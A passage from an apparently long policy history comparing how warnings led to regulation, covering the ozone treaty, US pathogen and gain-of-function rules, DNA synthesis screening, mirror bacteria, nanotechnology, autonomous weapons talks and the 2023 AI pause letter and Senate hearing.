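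The political scientist Peter Haas attributes the treaty to an epistemic community, a network of experts who share causal beliefs and policy aims and whom governments consult. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), he argues that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials spread information to governments and manufacturers, helped them write their policies, and affected both the timing and the strictness of the rules. The decision to leave out the ozone hole fits this account quite well. Experts disagreed about what had caused the hole, but they broadly agreed that continued growth in CFCs would deplete ozone, and the negotiators relied on that.

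The account explains the timing less well, because many of these experts had held the same basic view since the 1970s, through the years when nothing happened. Its definition of the community is also a problem. The members Haas identified, as listed in UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, include Molina, Rowland and Farman, but also Benedick, who led the American delegation. If the community includes people who negotiated the treaty, it is not surprising that it influenced the negotiations.

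Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), doubts that scientific agreement settled much. In her view, the facts allowed several policies, and the knowledge brokers who translated research for officials decided which facts seemed important. For example, they could stress how long chlorine would stay in the atmosphere rather than how little ozone had been lost so far. On this reading, the hole was left out of the calculations but still mattered because it made a cautious interpretation of the models more persuasive. Goodman and Bogart, in *The Negotiations Leading to the 1987 Montreal Protocol*, a teaching case for diplomats, also say the hole prompted the administration to intensify its talks. Its influence is very hard to measure, however, because it does not appear in the official reasoning.

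Benedick's book *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) gives the diplomats more credit, presenting the protocol as a precautionary agreement reached while the science was still uncertain. Setting the hole aside looks like good diplomacy, since any delegation could have used it to stall. But Benedick was describing his own work, and skilled diplomats had also produced the Vienna Convention, which set no limits.

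Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that much depended on organised assessments. An international review of the science in the mid-1980s gave governments a common basis for negotiation, though the ozone hole had been discovered too recently for the review to explain it. After Montreal, panels that included industry engineers showed how quickly each use of CFCs could end. Parson's account explains London better than Montreal, because the technology panels did not exist until the Montreal Protocol created them.

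Those who stress industry's interests can also explain why a treaty was reached even though the ozone hole was left out. DuPont's review in 1986 rested on production growth and the standard models. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues more generally that accounts centred on governments miss the power companies had because they controlled the technology. But DuPont had known of possible substitutes since the late 1970s and shelved them, so the prospect of profit alone was not enough to make it act. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves call the hole a political trigger and count the threat of domestic regulation among the causes.

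The lawsuit began six months before Farman's paper, and the EPA had floated a production freeze and tradable permits in 1980, when nobody knew there was a hole. So the hole cannot have been the source of those parts of the treaty. It could well have affected how far governments were willing to go in 1987, but the official papers exclude it, so they are a poor source for judging that effect.

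## Biosecurity since the 1990s: rules after scares, and rules that lapse

Governments could tighten the ozone treaty quickly because they already had a list of chemicals and a procedure for changing it. The United States also built on an existing list when it tightened controls on dangerous germs. In 1996 Congress ordered controls on transfers of listed pathogens, and within months of the anthrax letters of 2001 it extended them to anyone who possessed one. Rules on research that could be misused, a subject Asilomar's organisers had left out, have instead remained conditions of federal funding, and successive administrations have rewritten them.

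### A mail order for plague

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man who was trained in microbiology and had links to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies laboratories. He used a false letterhead to get an account. The supplier grew suspicious when he phoned to complain about slow delivery, and police found the unopened vials in his car. No law prohibited the purchase, so Harris pleaded guilty only to wire fraud.

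Stephen Morse of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) helped write the government's response and describes it in *Pathogen Security* (Morse 2015). The National Security Council started a review, which found that federal rules restricted access to the most dangerous plant and animal germs but not to germs that infect people. The health department set up a committee from about a dozen agencies to close the gap, and CDC presented the committee's framework to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 6 March 1996. Congress was already considering a large antiterrorism bill after the Oklahoma City bombing, and the framework became section 511 of that bill. President Clinton signed it on 24 April, seven weeks after the hearing.

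Section 511 told the health secretary to list dangerous agents, judging each by how badly it harms people, how easily it spreads, and whether vaccines or treatments exist. The first list had 46 entries, according to *Trimming tiers*. From April 1997, anyone who sent or received a listed agent had to register with CDC and have a suitable laboratory. For the laboratory standards, officials adopted a safety manual that CDC and NIH had already published. The American Society for Microbiology asked more than 11,000 members for comments on the draft, and the final rule included many of the suggestions.

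### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores, which infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked CDC for a list of every laboratory that held the strain used. CDC's list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that had held anthrax since before April 1997 did not have to register unless they had sent or received some since.

Congress closed this loophole in two steps. The USA PATRIOT Act, signed on 26 October 2001, made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose. It also barred some people, such as those with serious criminal convictions, from having any listed agent at all. The Act's original wording, which CustomsMobile reproduces, referred to the list in the existing regulation, so Congress did not have to decide which agents to cover.

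In June 2002 a second statute extended registration from transfer to possession and use. It added inspections, security requirements and background checks, and gave the Department of Agriculture similar powers over agents that threaten animals and plants. Congress also kept the 1996 regulations, treating them as if the health secretary had issued them under the new law, according to a note in the U.S. Code. CDC and the Department of Agriculture now jointly run the resulting Select Agent Program.

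After 12 November 2003, nobody could legally work with a listed agent without registering. The Federal Select Agent Program (2023) reports no confirmed thefts from registered laboratories since 2003. The program carried out 206 inspections in 2021, when 233 organisations were registered. These are its own figures, and no comparable record exists from before the law, so we cannot tell from them how much the law reduced the danger. The FBI later concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an Army laboratory scientist who had authorised access to the bacteria, so registration alone would not have stopped him.

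The scientists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman suggested that such controls might hinder research on vaccines and treatments, and so leave society more vulnerable. The program's figures partly support this concern. The number of registered organisations fell from 521 at the end of 2003 to 234 at the end of 2022, but the number of approved people rose from 7,636 to 8,516, so the work moved into fewer places without obviously shrinking. Officials have also changed the list several times without Congress having to reconsider the duty to register. The list had grown to 79 agents by 2008, and after a 2010 executive order they cut it to 66 and set stricter rules for the most dangerous.

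### Research that could be misused

Regulating a list of germs leaves open how to handle experiments that might make a germ more dangerous. In 2004 a National Research Council committee chaired by Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as work that would make a vaccine ineffective. It recommended that the university biosafety committees set up under the recombinant DNA guidelines review such work, and that the government create a national advisory board. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, created that year, could advise agencies but not give orders.

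The board's hardest case came in 2011, when two teams reported making H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals. The board first asked the journals to withhold details. In January 2012, flu researchers voluntarily paused the work for a year. In late March 2012 the government issued its first policy on "dual-use research of concern", meaning research that people could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The board reversed its advice the same week, and the journals published both papers.

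The policy covered federally funded projects that involved one of 15 listed agents and might produce one of seven outcomes. All 15 agents were already on the Select Agent list, and the outcomes broadly followed the Fink committee's. The government released two more documents in February 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. A final policy in September 2014 gave universities duties of their own and required funded scientists to tell their institutions about risky work with the same 15 agents, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*.

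Less than a month later, the White House went further and paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities such as easier spread. The pause followed safety lapses at federal laboratories that summer and lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them.

The advisory board began discussing another reform in January 2020, then stopped so that its members could work on the pandemic. Covid also changed the politics, because some people believed the virus had come from a laboratory. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) report that the pandemic strengthened critics' case for covering more viruses, including ones that kill only a tiny fraction of the people they infect. The Biden White House adopted a wider policy in May 2024, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen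 studies* (2024) described it as narrower than a proposal that had worried many scientists. Universities had a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to replace it within 120 days and suspended funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime.

The replacement arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The main versions compare as follows:

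| Year | What brought a project under the rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A listed agent (15 in all) and one of seven outcomes | Review by the funding agency |
| 2014 | Work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals | No new funding |
| 2017 | Work expected to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | Review by the health department before funding |
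| 2024 | A longer list of agents, or work that might give a pathogen pandemic potential | Two levels of review |
| 2026 | Any biological agent, one of seven outcomes and a risk of serious harm to society | No federal funding |

### The policy of July 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes that make research dangerous, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct pathogen. The list has barely changed since the 2012 policy, but over four presidencies administrations changed which pathogens it applied to and whether officials should review the work or refuse to fund it.

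A scientist applying for federal money must now state in writing whether the project could produce one of the outcomes. If it could, the university's review committee weighs the risks and benefits, and a single national board checks that the plan includes nothing on the banned list. The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists report no such risk. A scientist who finds that funded work may have gone beyond what the rules allow must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A laboratory or its whole institution can lose federal research money for up to five years for a breach.

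The funding ban does not cover purely computational work, such as designing a novel agent with an AI model, unless the work involves a foreign "entity of concern". The White House science office will convene a group to monitor that field instead.

The ban applies only if the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences", which the policy defines as an event with "a substantially negative outcome". Two careful biologists could read that phrase differently. The 2012 policy was easier to apply because a scientist could start by looking up the germ, before any harder questions, as biologists had done with the containment table of 1976. The White House deliberately dropped that first step, describing the change as a move from lists to risk.

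The text gives agencies 120 days in one place and 180 in another to issue their guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until they issue it and the review system is in place.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers request. In 2002 researchers announced that they had made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and in the mid-2000s private groups developed screening software that DNA companies could choose to use. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by government and industry. The Select Agent rules cover genetic material that can produce a whole listed virus, but not shorter sequences linked to danger, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

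The health department's voluntary 2010 guidance asked companies that sell synthetic DNA to verify customers and compare longer orders with the genetic sequences of select agents. In April 2024 the White House science office issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, carrying out part of the AI order that President Trump later revoked. The framework required recipients of federal research money to buy only from suppliers that followed its screening practices, but suppliers could certify their own compliance.

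That duty was to start on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, Trump's order on biological research told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months. Disagreement over the goal does not explain the gap, because the administration's own AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for screening.

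On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms:

- Federally funded laboratories must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the laboratory, only from approved suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
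- They must also check who their customers are, tell the authorities about flagged orders and store their records for eight years or more.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Unlike the 2024 framework, it provides for an outside body to test the screeners, and a laboratory that breaks the rules may face penalties under the law against defrauding the government. But NIST's duties under the policy depend on available funding.

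The biggest gap is that a company or individual spending private money can buy from a supplier that does not screen. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory for everyone. Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of American DNA manufacturers among the other signers. In the letter, prominent people both raised an alarm and proposed a specific rule. The manufacturers also had a commercial reason to sign, much as DuPont did with CFCs, because firms that screened were losing business to rivals that avoided the expense.

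Congress has two suitable bills on gene synthesis screening. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would cover every supplier selling to American customers and subject screening to audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. A House bill, H.R. 10197, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 31 August 2026. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative is already aiming for a single combined bill early in the next Congress.

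*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the idea's momentum to support from both parties, industry backing and recent biosecurity incidents, and lists gridlock in Congress among the main obstacles. The proposal looks ready by Kingdon's tests, since it is feasible, companies accept the cost, and few people object to its values, but it still has no statute sixteen years after the first guidance.

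### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* warned about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. The scientists thought it would take at least a decade to make one. The group, some of whom had been working towards such organisms, proposed that nobody try unless evidence emerged that it would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for it.

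Like the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, the warning named a narrow activity to stop and asked funders to act. Scientists met to discuss the subject in Paris and Manchester in 2025. Nineteen months after the warning, the American government met the request to funders in a short footnote to its policy of July 2026. The footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the outcomes that federal money may not support, so the policy's rules on statements, audits and penalties all apply to it. Officials had written those rules in response to a different worry, about viruses escaping from laboratories.

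The rule imposed little burden because no industry depended on mirror bacteria and few researchers wanted to make them. It does not bind private laboratories or other countries. No government had yet banned the work by law, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the policy by the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, and scientists were divided over the ban.

### Too broad and too weak

Researchers who find the rules too broad cite the projects stopped by the 2025 suspension. Of about 40 projects, roughly half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some of the others were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. If officials stopped such work under the order's wording, scientists have reason to fear a permanent policy that uses similar wording, covers every biological agent and threatens a five-year loss of funding. A university unsure which research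 is restricted will probably avoid some permitted research too. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, who thinks the policy is intended "to put a chill" on infectious disease research generally.

The microbiology society also argues that shutting down such research will leave the country less able to deal with infectious diseases and future outbreaks. Scientists alter pathogens partly to predict how they will evolve and to design vaccines. The society's strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead. The policy does allow scientists to develop essential medical countermeasures, but a scientist studying how a virus changes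 may not know for years whether the work will lead to one.

Critics who find the rules too weak argue that a virus escaping from a privately funded laboratory is just as dangerous as one from a federally funded laboratory. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* reports that in 2022 Boston University defended a contested coronavirus experiment partly by saying that federal money had not paid for it. The White House concedes the point in the first footnote of its 2026 policy, which states that only further legislation can stop all such work by American institutions. Critics also object that scientists make the first judgement about their own projects. Under the new policy, a board may audit scientists' statements that their work is not covered, but it does not have to.

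Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has argued for tighter control for years, offers the most useful assessments here because his view has varied with the text of each policy. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the 2024 policy deserved an A minus, praising its clarity but regretting how little the public would learn about risky projects. He said the 2026 policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", a complaint about vagueness that people on both sides can share.

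The screening policy has drawn similar criticism. The biologist Kevin Esvelt welcomed it as a start, but said that its 50-nucleotide minimum and its restriction to federally funded buyers left gaps (王方, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*). Gronvall noted that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use.

### Why only the pathogen list became law

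The pathogen list was much easier to write into law than rules based on what an experiment might produce. Legislators can name plague in a statute, owners can register their vials, and inspectors can look for them. The result of an experiment is uncertain until someone does the work, and judging it in advance takes expertise that legislators lack.

The events also differed in how clearly they exposed a gap in the rules. After the plague order and the anthrax letters, officials could identify the exact duty that was missing, and a committee or an existing list was available to fill the gap. These cases therefore fit Birkland's conditions for a disaster that changes policy. The bird flu papers harmed nobody, and investigators never agreed on where Covid came from, so neither showed which specific rule to add.

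The executive branch could also act on research without Congress, because agencies already funded most of the work in question and could attach conditions to the money. This made a quick response possible in 2012 and 2014, but it also reduced the pressure for a statute. A 2022 spending law did require the White House science office to maintain a policy on the riskiest pathogen research, and left nearly all of the policy's content to the executive branch.

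There is a reasonable argument for that arrangement. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, summarised two decades of biosecurity rules for a Senate committee and said that policy seldom moves as fast as science, which calls for "flexible, responsive oversight instruments" (Wolinetz, 2024). A statute that covered only the 15 agents listed in 2012 might have left out the next coronavirus.

Still, flexibility has had serious drawbacks since 2024. Universities and DNA suppliers prepared for two policies that the White House withdrew within days of their starting dates, then waited well over a year for replacements. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that a later administration could revise the November 2026 screening policy too.

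Some funding conditions last, however. The recombinant DNA guidelines have been a condition of NIH grants since 1976, and NIH did not propose replacing them entirely until August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026). For most of that time presidents took little interest in the guidelines, and NIH could amend them quietly. Pathogen research lost that protection after Covid, when it became a national political issue. Executive rules are therefore least secure on the subjects that cause the most alarm.

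The Select Agent law avoids much of this problem by dividing the work between Congress and agencies. Congress fixed the duty to register, the inspections and the penalties, and left the list of regulated pathogens and toxins to agencies, which must review it at least every two years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes the same division for DNA screening. Congress would require every supplier to screen, and the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules within a year and review them every two years.

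## Nanotechnology and autonomous weapons: two warnings without a binding rule

Neither the warning about nanotechnology nor the one about autonomous weapons led to a binding rule of its own. Both subjects were harder to regulate than plague, which Congress could put on a list because it exists and biologists agree on what it is. The nanotechnology warning concerned microscopic machines that nobody had built and that many chemists thought impossible. Armies were already developing autonomous weapons, but governments struggled to define them.

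### Machines that copy themselves

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecular machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one machine would become nearly 69 billion in ten hours. If such machines could feed on living things, they might consume the biosphere, an outcome Drexler called "gray goo".

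The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, published guidelines in 2000 that cited the NIH rules on recombinant DNA as a precedent. Their main principle was that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural environment. Biologists had used much the same idea when they weakened *E. coli* so that it would die outside the laboratory. But the guidelines were voluntary, and no agency was funding replicators, so none could make the principle a condition of its grants.

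Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a much larger audience in April 2000 with a *Wired* essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were unusually dangerous because their products could reproduce. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up some lines of research altogether, but did not specify which experiments should stop or who would decide.

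Joy's warning came at a bad time, because Washington already saw nanotechnology as a source of growth. In January President Clinton had proposed spending nearly $500 million on it in the coming year. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, also disputed the danger, arguing in 2001 that the "fingers" of an assembler would be too thick and too sticky to place individual atoms. Drexler replied that his designs did not need such fingers, and the two were still arguing in print at the end of 2003.

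That December, Congress passed a law to fund nanotechnology research and order a one-time study of subjects including self-replicating machines. The National Research Council reported in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing systems would be able to do, and Congress took no further action on the matter.

### From grey goo to sunscreen

In April 2003, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. He had apparently read a report by ETC Group, a Canadian campaign group that wanted a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Charles later denied using the phrase and dismissed the idea of planet-eating robots as science fiction. He said he was instead concerned that an untested technology might bring an unpleasant surprise, as the drug thalidomide had.

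In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), discussed self-replicating machines in an annex. The two academies had found no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible, and they focused instead on particles that companies were already putting into products such as sunscreen.

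Small particles may behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance, partly because they have more surface for their mass on which to react. A gram of spherical 10-nanometre particles has 1,000 times the surface area of a gram of spherical 10-micrometre particles. Safety tests on the coarse powder might miss a danger from the fine one, yet the law generally treated the two as the same chemical.

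The academies rejected a moratorium. They recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances, that scientific advisers assess them before companies could use them in consumer products, and that factories handle them as if they were hazardous. Regulators could do most of this under existing law, and several did so gradually:

- The city of Berkeley, California, required companies to disclose the nanoparticles they handled from December 2006, by amending its ordinance on hazardous materials.
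- The European Union's cosmetics regulation of 2009 defined a nanomaterial partly by size, from 1 to 100 nanometres. From July 2013 companies had to mark such ingredients "nano" on the label and notify the European Commission of many products six months before sale.
- The EU's general chemicals law required specific information on nanoforms from January 2020.
- The American EPA decided in 2008 that a nanoscale version of a known chemical was not automatically a new one. In 2017 it required companies to report on such materials once.

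### A fizzle or a correction

No government adopted the relinquishment Joy called for, or any rule on replicators. The more detailed warning about nanoparticles from ETC Group and the academies led to binding law within about a decade.

There is a strong case that this was a sensible correction. In 2004 regulators could measure a particle and find out who sold it, but they had no replicator to examine. Waiting also carried little risk, because no laboratory was close to building one. Evidence that particles could cause harm appeared in 2008, when a team led by Craig Poland reported that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like damage in mice. Drexler himself wrote with Chris Phoenix in 2004 that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming replicators, though someone might still build them on purpose.

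Critics can reasonably object that regulators took up the question that suited their existing tools, much as Schiff found that American agencies did with AI ethics. Nobody had the job of watching for early signs of a replicator. The British government also declined to set up the dedicated toxicity research centre that the academies had recommended, so even the accepted danger got less attention than the government's advisers wanted.

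For replicators, only one of the six questions, the duty, had a serious draft answer, which came from Foresight. The other five stayed open because experts disputed whether the danger was real, and an agency will not hire inspectors for a machine its advisers consider impossible.

### Two letters about killer robots

Few experts doubted that autonomous weapons were possible. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a letter soon signed by more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers, as well as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The signatories called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Their example was armed quadcopters that could search for and kill people who met set criteria, and they excluded drones whose targets a human chooses. The letter was closer to a rule than most warnings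 from prominent people, because it proposed a ban and roughly described what the ban would cover.

In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies sent a vaguer letter to the governments discussing autonomous weapons, asking them to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". An expert group was due to hold its first meeting on the day of the letter, but the organisers had cancelled it because some states had not paid their dues.

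Before either letter, campaign groups had pressed for a ban, and talks had begun in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty is designed to let states add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties include all the major military powers, which the Dutch government considers an important advantage over some other weapons treaties. The parties created the expert group in 2016, and it started work in November 2017.

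### Defining the weapon

For years the delegations could not agree on how to define autonomous weapons. In 2018 China proposed that the term should cover only weapons that, among other things, nobody could switch off once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would have restricted them hardly at all. The United States used a much broader definition, covering any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

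In 2023 the parties told the group to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch chair then wrote a "rolling text" and revised it after each round of comments. Small changes in wording could affect which weapons the text covered. Article 36 (2025), a British group that campaigns on weapons law, worried that the phrase "integrated combination" might cover only weapons with all their parts in one physical unit, and so exclude a system with its sensors, software and missiles spread over several vehicles. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation made the same objection and backed an alternative from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

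The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), partly addressed this by changing the phrase to "functionally integrated combination". It described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A drone that a soldier tells to attack any tank it finds in a valley during the next hour fits this description, even though a person chose the type of target. The drone would not fit if its software picked out a tank and the soldier had to approve the shot.

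The group accepted this wording only provisionally, since nothing was final until everything was. Still, disagreement about the definition had delayed the talks without proving impossible to settle. The draft also went some way towards answering the six questions:

| Question | Answer in the draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Coverage | States, parties to armed conflicts and individuals |
| Trigger | Developing or using a weapon that fits the description |
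| Duty | Never use one that cannot comply with the laws of war; keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| Checking | Each state reviews its own weapons; sharing practices is voluntary |
| Breach | Each state investigates and suppresses violations under its own jurisdiction |
| Legal authority | Left open |

Most of the outright prohibitions repeated existing law, which already forbids attacks on civilians and weapons that strike indiscriminately. The newer provisions, such as limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate, used the word "should". In a working paper published by the United Nations (2025), 44 states nonetheless welcomed the draft's "two-tier" approach, which would ban some systems and restrict others, and considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

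### Cuts in September, a new verb in November

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the United States wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, and that Russia, India and Turkey took a similar view. The United States argued that the laws of war already provide a framework, and it lobbied at least six governments to support its position on the draft.

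The *Washington Post* later reported that, in a closed meeting on the last day, American and Russian diplomats had negotiators remove requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users take ethics into account, and that a person review targets chosen by AI before a strike. It also reported that each country brought about ten lawyers and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. Tan (2026) relayed this account for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*.

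A 2023 Pentagon directive contained provisions similar to several of those cut, including human checks on autonomous weapons. The United States had therefore shown that such rules were workable, at least on paper. It objected to accepting them internationally, though in June 2026 President Trump had also ordered an update of the directive. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still called the remaining text a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

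The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a proposal from Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, to negotiate a protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) tracks changes to the wording. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press reported the same outcome.

A clear majority backed the proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening its main terms were in square brackets, which mark text still in dispute. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning, the text no longer included a promise of a treaty, but states were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced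 "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

The group now has a mandate for 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether the result will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

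### What a majority could not do

A treaty had broad support among states. By September, Automated Decision Research had counted 76 states, 70 of them parties to the CCW, that accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations. The UN General Assembly had also passed resolutions on the subject, the first in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favour. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations on an instrument. This time the United States voted against, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

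Such resolutions do not bind states, and the CCW decides by consensus. Any one party can stop a proposal, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains, so agreements tend to go only as far as the least willing party will accept. Parties to the ozone treaty, by contrast, can tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote. The convention's most recent protocol dates from 2003. In August 2024, Article 36 (2024) predicted that the consensus procedure would weaken that session's draft and make agreement unlikely. The deepest cuts came two years later, but they did happen through the consensus procedure.

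Supporters of a binding rule could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as campaigners and sympathetic governments frustrated with it did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could settle all six questions, but it would not bind the states that most want the weapons. The main argument for it is that it might still make their use less respectable.

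### Why a disaster does not explain the difference

Recombinant DNA, like nanotechnology and autonomous weapons, had no catastrophe to force governments to act. But the biologists who warned about it could pause the work themselves, and they needed agreed rules to resume it. The researchers who signed the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons could refuse to build them, but armies could hire other people. The nanotechnology warning was about replicators, and there was no work on them to pause.

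Events have not obviously helped the campaign against autonomous weapons either. A UN panel reported in 2021 that drones able to attack without a link to an operator had hunted retreating fighters in Libya, but it did not establish whether they had killed anyone on their own. Drones have since become central to the war in Ukraine. This may have worried governments more, but it has also shown armies how useful such weapons can be.

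The CCW's record suggests that its members can agree on a ban by consensus, even without a prior disaster. In 1995 they adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before armies had put them into general use. The signers of the 2015 letter cited that ban as a precedent. Negotiators had defined the weapon narrowly, by its intended purpose, and the major powers were willing to give it up. Negotiators now have a workable draft definition of autonomous weapons too, but the United States and Russia want to keep these weapons.

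## The 2023 AI warnings and the United States executive order

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter about AI in general. ChatGPT was less than four months old, and OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-4, eight days earlier. Two more prominent warnings followed in May. On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report on their most powerful models. The order came seven months after the March letter, compared with thirteen years between the first ozone paper and the Montreal Protocol, but little of its detail came from the warnings.

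### A letter, a hearing and a sentence

The letter's signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The signers also wanted new regulators, tracking of powerful systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks, auditors, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to handle economic and political disruption. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures.

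The letter listed many institutions with almost no detail about any of them, and it contained no measure of "more powerful". The Future of Life Institute's staff had written it after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Nine days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the total computation in a training run, so that a pause could apply above some threshold, but did not propose a number. The FAQs also cited Asilomar as a precedent. However, the biologists of 1974 had stopped their own experiments and had a federal agency ready to write the rules. Most of the 2023 signers did not run the laboratories they wanted to pause, and no leading laboratory announced that it would pause.

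On 16 May a Senate subcommittee heard three witnesses: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery of IBM; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry. Senator John Kennedy asked each for two or three rules in plain English, adding "please don't just use concepts". Their answers, from Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, differed considerably:

| Witness | What should trigger the rule | Duty | Who should check |
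|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Models above a certain level of capability | Get a licence and pass set tests before release, for example on whether the model can copy itself | A new agency and independent auditors |
| Marcus | Release to very large numbers of people | Pass a safety review like the one for new drugs | A monitoring agency that can recall products |
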